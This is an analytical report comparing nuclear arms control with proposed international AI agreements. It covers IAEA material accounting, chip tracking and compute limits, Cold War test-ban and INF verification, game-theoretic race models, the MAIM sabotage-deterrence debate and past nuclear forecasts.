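How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb, since they need to discover a theft before the bomb is finished. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

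The plant's operator keeps accounts, much as a shop does with its stock:

1. Measure the material in one area of the plant.
2. Add everything that arrives over the following months and subtract everything that leaves.
3. Measure what is there at the end.
4. Compare the result with what the accounts predict. Any gap is "material unaccounted for".

Inspectors check these accounts by counting containers, weighing some and sending samples to a laboratory. They can't test every container, so they pick some at random. If someone has taken material from one container in ten in a large store, testing 22 gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the affected containers (1 − 0.9²²). Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance for the most sensitive material.

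Even plutonium cannot be accounted for exactly. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of it a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without a clear gap in the accounts. Cameras and tamper-evident seals partly make up for this uncertainty.

Critics also think the official amounts are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, which would make one kilogram of plutonium significant. But either threshold would stay useful for decades, because the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

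### Secret plants

Baker finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the safeguards that the NPT requires. Countries that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so while under these safeguards, and Iraq put its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

Experts think the negotiators of the original safeguards left this gap partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. In countries that have accepted it, inspectors can ask to visit nearly any location and can wipe surfaces to pick up stray uranium particles. They found such particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. But they still depend on intelligence agencies to tell them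 where to look. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished ruling out undeclared material in 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger agreement.

A hidden data centre would be harder to detect than a hidden nuclear plant, because it leaves no telltale particles for inspectors to collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Finding one would also be weaker evidence of wrongdoing, since a company might hide a data centre from its competitors, while a country has almost no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant.

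### Counting chips

Girish Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for tracking AI chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that governments can detect, count and withhold large collections of chips, and that very few firms can make the chips. None of this is true of data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of enforcing an AI treaty into three parts:

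- tracking new chips from the factory to a registered data centre;
- checking what registered data centres do with their chips;
- finding chips that nobody has registered.

Tracking new chips looks the most feasible. The most advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and they also need fast memory that only three companies make. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. This is the optimists' best argument, and in this respect chips may well be easier to control than uranium.

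Checking what the chips do is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would keep inspectors or other monitors on site continuously and require operators to switch off any chips the monitors couldn't vouch for. Belfield describes a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip being used for an unreported training run may answer late. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

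Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and spies. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. They also think cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The human layers are closer to ready, but they work only if some of the people who know about the cheating are willing to talk or are bad at lying.

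Unregistered chips are the weakest point in verification, as secret plants were for the IAEA. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI had no power to inspect, so a treaty that required owners to declare their chips should make more of them traceable.

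Large data centres are also easy to see. One with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One researcher trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. In the test, it found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

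That is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But none of the owners was trying to hide their site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately concealed facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding the buildings.

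### A fixed limit on training compute

Most proposed treaties limit the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that a developer may use to train a model. The limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations because they consider the resulting models dangerous, and better methods triple training efficiency each year. After t years, developers can match the capability of a model trained at the original limit using 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations. The table assumes that training takes 90 days and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, and uses about a kilowatt.

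| Years after signing | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power | Uranium-235 in a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | 25 kg |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 11 MW | 25 kg |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 MW | 25 kg |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | 25 kg |

If the limit stays at 10²⁶, developers can legally train the dangerous model with a third of the permitted compute after one year, and with a twenty-seventh after three years. If governments keep lowering the limit, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. In this example, the site needed drops below 10 megawatts a few weeks into the second year. A cheat willing to train for longer could use a site that small sooner, since 10,000 chips could complete the original run in about 290 days.

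A hidden stock of chips also becomes more dangerous over time. A cheat with 3,600 chips would need more than two years to train the banned model if it started immediately, but only 90 days if it started two years later.

Kamel (2024) also says in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target". Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. That would keep the limit up to date, but it wouldn't help inspectors find a site the size of a supermarket.

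The threefold rate is an assumption, and a slower rate would give inspectors more time. It is also easy to confuse with how fast the price of using a model falls. That price can fall because chips get cheaper or because developers find ways to run models more efficiently. A tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance would therefore not justify replacing the 3 in the formula with 10, which would imply that training needs only a thousandth of the compute after three years.

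### Leaks that accounting can't catch

Material accounting works for plutonium because removing any leaves less in the store. Inspectors could account for every chip in a building and still miss the theft of model weights, because copying the weights leaves the original unchanged.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, creates a similar gap. The original developer has already done the compute-intensive training, perhaps legally and years earlier, so the copier's own training run can stay below the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses a related problem by setting a limit ten times lower for further training of an existing model. Enforcing that limit would still require detecting these smaller runs.

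Many developers also publish their model weights. If the best downloadable model were three months behind the best closed ones, a thief who stole a newly released closed model would gain only about three months over someone who waited for an open one. A treaty could stop future open releases if it bound the developers of those models. Otherwise, limits on everyone else would not keep a new ability out of circulation for long.

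### Three inspections or seven

The history of nuclear negotiations gives some idea of whether negotiators run into technical or political limits first. By late 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to end nuclear tests. Seismologists could detect many underground explosions from far away but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites.

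Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, said that his negotiators had cut their request from 12–20 visits a year to 8–10. He had hoped that Khrushchev would raise his figure of two or three. Khrushchev had the impression that an American negotiator had already suggested two to four.

The two sides met ten times in January 1963. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise, but the Soviets broke off the talks at the end of the month. By then the Americans wanted seven visits and the Soviets would allow three.

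Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials disagreed among themselves about how many visits they needed.

Some arithmetic supports Daley. If there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would choose sites more carefully than that, but it is still hard to believe that four extra visits would have turned a worthless treaty into a sound one.

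In April, Western ambassadors offered to spread about 30 visits over seven years, slightly more than four a year, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks reports that on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

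Technology therefore strongly influenced the treaty, because governments banned the tests they could detect without on-site inspections. But governments had kept inspectors out for political reasons, and better instruments have not solved that problem. A network of about 300 monitoring stations has since detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, yet the 1996 treaty that would ban every test is still not in force because some countries that must ratify it have not.

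### Inspectors outside the missile factory

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and accepted the kind of inspection that Khrushchev had refused. Baker describes teams of 30 monitors who lived beside the other country's missile assembly plants. They were not allowed inside, but they watched the fence around the clock and checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that Americans kept watch outside a Russian factory for two decades, while Russians did the same in Utah.

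Most of this work required fences, scales and tape measures, all of which existed in 1963. The main change was that the governments became willing to accept inspections. The Soviet Union had still rejected them, for fear of espionage, in the missile talks that ended in 1972.

The Center for Humane Technology argues the opposite, that nuclear agreements became possible largely because of technology, since rivals could not trust each other until they had tools to count warheads and uranium. Satellites did allow the superpowers to limit missiles in 1972 without inspectors, but the argument explains the INF Treaty much less well.

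*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly the parties check each other. The score was based on criteria such as the number of verification methods, how far inspectors can go and whether a party can refuse a visit. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions.

| Agreement | Parties | Score |
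|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | United States, Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | United States, Russia | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | Many | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many | 18.8 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does, and that the strictest checks came from pairs of rivals with equal reason and ability to demand them. The researchers chose the weights behind the scores, but it would be hard to choose weights that put the Biological Weapons Convention near the top, because it has no agreed verification system. The scores also measure how intensive the checks are rather than whether they work. New START dropped the permanent monitors outside factories, reportedly because they were expensive and not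 very useful.

This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China but discouraging for a worldwide one. It also suggests that Panda and McKeon are right that the main obstacles to nuclear verification are political.

### What a rival could learn from the logs

AI negotiators would need each other's consent to inspections sooner than missile negotiators did. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a data centre is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to see records of what the chips are doing, and those records might also reveal how a company trains its models.

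Daley gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. This would be less demanding than a ban, since neither country would have to stop training. Letting a rival see more allows it to verify more, but also gives it more to copy or exploit. Better software for analysing the records makes this problem worse because it can extract secrets as well as detect cheating. Daley also notes that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

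Cryptography may help with the secrecy. Lawfare describes methods by which one side runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that the result is genuine without revealing the data. Nuclear inspectors had nothing like this for most of their history and had to look at sensitive equipment in person. If these methods can be made to work for large training runs, governments might accept checks they would otherwise refuse. The first limit on verifying registered data centres is therefore probably political, and engineers can help ease it. Small hidden sites are limited first by the technical problem of detecting them, which goodwill between governments won't solve.

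Baker advises starting with a modest system that governments can strengthen quickly when they have the will. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers let inspectors check medium-range missiles before long-range ones. The difficulty is that this process takes time. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that systems like the INF Treaty's took decades to build. The IAEA was forty years old when it adopted the Additional Protocol, but over those decades it had not become any easier to enrich uranium in a space as small as a shipping container.

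## Models of racing and deterrence carried over from nuclear strategy

Governments that can't verify each other's promises may race or threaten each other. Nuclear strategists studied both situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, and writers on AI have borrowed their methods. A model can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real governments or companies satisfy them. The best available check is how nuclear rivals behaved.

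### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. If µ is small, teams differ little in skill, and cutting corners decides the race.
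- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

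Take two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) with µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either team is.

1. If both choose the same s, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.
2. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d. Winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains d × s.
3. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs d × ½.
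4. Cutting therefore pays as long as s is above ½. Both teams stop there, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Each team still wins half the time, as it would have with full precautions, so both have taken the risk for nothing. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for other races:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
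| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is lower when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more to the outcome. Surprisingly, it is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

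This would count against treaty inspections, which may reveal who is ahead, but the ignorance column now describes almost nobody. Armstrong and colleagues justified that column on the grounds that teams in 2013 didn't know how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare their models on public tests, so the realistic choice is between the other two columns, where openness is sometimes safer. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager 2024) finds that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, while those who discover they are close cut safety sharply. On balance, openness is safer unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

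### How safer technology can make a race riskier

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) added the option of waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology until one of them can use it without risk. Before then, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Losing the race also harms a state, but always less than a disaster would.

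Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state uses it, but states may then use it more often. Suppose a weapon has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time states use it, and they would use it in one crisis out of ten. The overall risk per crisis is 2 percent. If engineers halve the danger and states then use the weapon in half of all crises, the risk rises to 5 percent.

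The model produces the same effect. In an example with fairly low enmity, Stafford and colleagues start with one state ahead and vary how dangerous the powerful version is. The last column follows from their settings, assuming the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour.

| Danger of the powerful version | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | About 4% |
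| 18% | Leader uses the weaker version, both use the powerful one if tied | About 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version they have at every stage | About 17% |

A safety improvement from 21 to 16 percent makes the race about four times as dangerous. Even an improvement to 5 percent would leave it slightly riskier than before.

This happens only if the states are holding back from the most powerful version, which they will do only if the weaker one is reasonably safe and works fairly well. The improvement must also be large enough to make them switch to the powerful version but too small to make the technology safe. If they already use the powerful version at every stage, any improvement helps. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when the states are bitter enemies, who take more risks anyway, than when they are mild rivals.

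In 2022 Stafford and colleagues gave fully autonomous weapons as a possible example, because the major armed forces had refrained from fielding them. Recent battlefield reports suggest that armies have since begun to field them. If so, the argument against making the weapons safer has become weaker.

In the model, a close race is more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have a chance. When enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it has, the race is more dangerous while one side is behind. The laggard then gambles on technology it barely understands, and the leader may hurry to finish first. Hatz summarises the model as showing the particular danger of closely matched competitors, which covers only the first case.

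### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to accelerate. The first to build AGI receives A, the other receives a smaller amount B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c.

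If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. With a shared cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. With a shared cost of 30, neither gains by accelerating while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race will still want to race.

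That last result depends on the model's questionable assumption that one country's haste creates all the danger, so a second country can join the race without adding to it. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If each racing country added to the danger, holding back alone could be the better choice, and much of the argument that "we must race because they will" would disappear.

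### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American leaders raced against a rival much weaker than they thought. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, official estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

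The episode supports Trager's point that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so increase the risk. It fits less well with the idea that states adjust once they have better information. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of domestic politics, which none of these models includes. The Air Force had wanted far more missiles, and officials doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

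In 1962 Khrushchev, now visibly behind, sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. This looks like the frustrated laggard's gamble. One case doesn't confirm the model, but it gives some reason to worry about a humiliated rival as well as one who is level in the race.

An exaggerated estimate of Chinese AI could have a similar effect by starting a crash programme that continues after the estimate is shown to be wrong. Underestimating Chinese AI is also possible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.

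### What mutual assured destruction requires

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so that neither gains by attacking. The threat does its work by never being carried out. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven things that make it credible, of which four matter most here:

- **Survivable forces.** Enough weapons have to survive a surprise attack. Submarines are the best example, since an attacker can't destroy what it can't find.
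- **A visible attack.** Radar and satellites detect missiles in flight, and nobody disputes that a nuclear attack crosses a line.
- **A known attacker.** The victim has to know whom to strike back at.
- **Certain retaliation.** The attacker must expect the reply to get through and to do unacceptable damage.

The Cold War met these conditions imperfectly. Early-warning systems gave false alarms, several of which could have led to war. MAD also depends on leaders who care about survival and understand their situation.

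### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a counterpart for superintelligence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument, with details from later replies to critics, is roughly this:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
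2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would behave well. They would also suffer if it lost control of the system.
3. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage, because they need huge, hot data centres, depend on fragile supply chains and have poor security.
4. Rivals will therefore sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and governments that expect this will hold back.

Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence through the threat of sabotage to arise without anyone planning it, but they think governments should make it safer by discussing where the limits are, allowing some inspection and building data centres away from cities.

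MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation, while MAIM threatens an attack to stop a rival from building advanced AI, which makes it closer to preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept much of this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

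### The four conditions applied to AI

Nuclear rivalries are calmer when missiles are protected from attack, because their owners don't have to fire in a hurry. MAIM instead depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, since a protected project would alarm rivals who could no longer stop it easily. AI projects are therefore better compared to cities, which the superpowers agreed to leave mostly undefended when they limited missile defences in 1972.

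Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI projects will stay vulnerable, since developers could train models underground or across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centers are hard to bury because they are large and hot, and that protecting them would take time and money that a racing developer can't spare. They seem right for now, but if developers did protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

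The weakest point is whether governments can see when a rival nears the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing that line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a developer could approach the line in small steps that never justify an attack. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular, because a government would threaten sabotage to get transparency but would need transparency to know when to carry out the threat.

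Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years and that vague limits can deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague limits deter, since perhaps nobody with the ability wanted to attack the grid. A threat doesn't need an exact trigger, but a country knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas an AI developer might sincerely believe it is doing ordinary research.

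Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is responsible. That works if sabotage is meant only to do damage. It doesn't fit their other claim, that a state can use early attacks to warn a rival it has gone too far, because a developer whose servers fail mysteriously may blame a bug or the wrong country.

For AI, the last condition, certain retaliation, depends on whether sabotage works. MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

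Hendrycks and Khoja regard delay as useful, because MAIM only has to work for some years while governments build something more reliable. But the threat of delay is a weak deterrent to a government that believes the winner of the race will rule the world. Fear of retaliation might also deter the would-be saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

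Some critics also exaggerate by blaming MAIM for dangers that would exist in any race for superintelligence, such as poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs. Hendrycks and Khoja are right to object, because governments will spy on rival projects and consider attacking them with or without a theory of deterrence.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American projects badly enough to delay them by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The result is sensitive to the guesses, since three estimates of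 80 percent would give 51 percent and three of 50 percent would give 13 percent.

### When sabotage would be worth the risk

A simple calculation shows why the unclear threshold matters so much. A government gains by sabotaging a rival's project if

P(the project is a real threat) × P(sabotage works) × loss if the rival succeeds > expected cost of retaliation

If the loss from domination is 100 and the loss from a major war is 200, a 10 percent chance that sabotage starts that war makes the expected loss from retaliation 20. Sabotage would probably work early in a project, when the signs are still ambiguous. By the time they are clearer, research is moving so fast that sabotage would probably fail.

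| When the government acts | Project is a real threat | Sabotage works | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15% | 90% | 13.5 |
| Late | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| At a clear threshold, if there were one | 80% | 90% | 72 |

Without a clear threshold, sabotage is never worth a cost of 20, so a rival that works this out can ignore the threat.

Now suppose the chance of war is 5 percent, so that the cost is 10. An early attack gains 3.5 on average. Waiting gains less, because fewer than one in five such projects would later look 80 percent likely to be a threat, and a late attack on one of those gains only 6. The government therefore attacks early, on weak evidence, although 85 percent of the projects it attacks are harmless. A clear threshold would solve both problems, since the government could wait until its rival crossed it, and the rival would believe that the government would then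 act.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. In this example, the saboteur's threat is empty if the chance of war is 10 percent, but if it is 5 percent the saboteur would attack at the slightest provocation. No intelligence service could measure that difference. The two governments might also estimate the chance differently. If the developer assumes 10 percent and the saboteur assumes 5, the developer goes ahead and the saboteur attacks.

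AI Frontiers describes how such an attack might happen. In its scenario, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Each side may also attack because it expects the other to attack first.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest historical test of the idea that whoever gets a decisive technology first will dominate. The United States got the bomb first but did not dominate. The Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and built its own bomb.

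The Americans didn't use the monopoly to stop the Soviet project either. Bombs and known targets were scarce, and in May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. Moral objections mattered too. The Americans would also have had little warning, because the CIA's most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, almost four years too late.

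Later governments did attack nuclear programmes, but they chose countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. American officials considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. These cases suggest that MAIM would work better against a weak country than between the United States and China, the rivals it mainly concerns.

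Supporters of MAIM can reply that superintelligence would be different. The Americans had to make bombs slowly, one at a time, whereas a superintelligence might design better weapons and a better successor within months. The American nuclear monopoly doesn't rule this out, but it does show that possessing a weapon isn't enough for dominance, since the leader also needs enough weapons, a way to use them and the will to do so. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival could steal the leading model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back.

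A country that can survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack the leader. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) similarly favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Both proposals keep the ability to absorb an attack without having to strike first, a part of nuclear strategy that MAIM gives up. They would fail if the first superintelligence could disarm every rival before anyone reacted. In that case, even risky sabotage might be the better choice.

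## Nuclear forecasts checked against what happened

Arguments about racing and sabotage depend on a guess about how likely a disaster is. People have published forecasts about nuclear technology since 1945, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Most of the famous ones were wrong, including hopeful ones about electricity and frightening ones about war. The reason they were wrong is harder to establish. A predicted disaster may not happen because the forecast was bad, people heeded the warning, or they were lucky.

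### What people predicted

President Kennedy described up to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s as a possibility, although he is often quoted as predicting it. When a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a test ban, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb.

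The British novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow was much more definite. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to American scientists, he said that an agreement to stop nuclear tests was a risk, but that the results of going without one were certain. The arms race would speed up, China and several other states would have bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He reasoned that if enough states made enough weapons, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some off.

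Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell thought that only a world government could prevent ruin. Einstein wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1945 that war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, but he declined to say when it would come, so nobody can check his forecast. Russell wrote in 1950 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly on major weapons.

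The best-known energy forecast came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. In 1954 he told science writers that their children would probably enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He said he was speaking only for himself, because a serious government body should not make predictions. Days later he repeated the prediction on the radio in answer to a question about "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. Some supporters of nuclear power say he meant fusion, on which the AEC was secretly working, but Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers.

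In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* compares this with the 99 gigawatts that existed in 1994. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, so the forecast implied roughly 1,000 reactors. The country had 104 in 2000.

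| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 (Russell) | 1950 | None of them |
| Electricity too cheap to meter (Strauss) | 1954 | Still metered |
| Without a test agreement, China and several others armed within 6 years and bombs going off within 10 (Snow) | 1960 | Partial test ban in 1963, China armed in 1964, no nuclear explosions except tests |
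| 40 gigawatts of US nuclear power by 1980 (AEC) | 1962 | About 52 |
| 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts succeed (Kennedy) | 1963 | 6 and 7, counting Israel |
| 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000 (AEC) | 1972 | About 98 |

These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so the table can't show how often nuclear forecasters were right. The Spectator recalled in March 1954 that scientists had expected, after Hiroshima, that both halves of the world would own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years, a correct forecast that hardly anyone quotes.

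### Why the reactors never came

People in the industry explained at the time why Strauss was wrong. The president of a Cleveland electricity company called the phrase "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, somebody would still have to pay for the power station and the wires.

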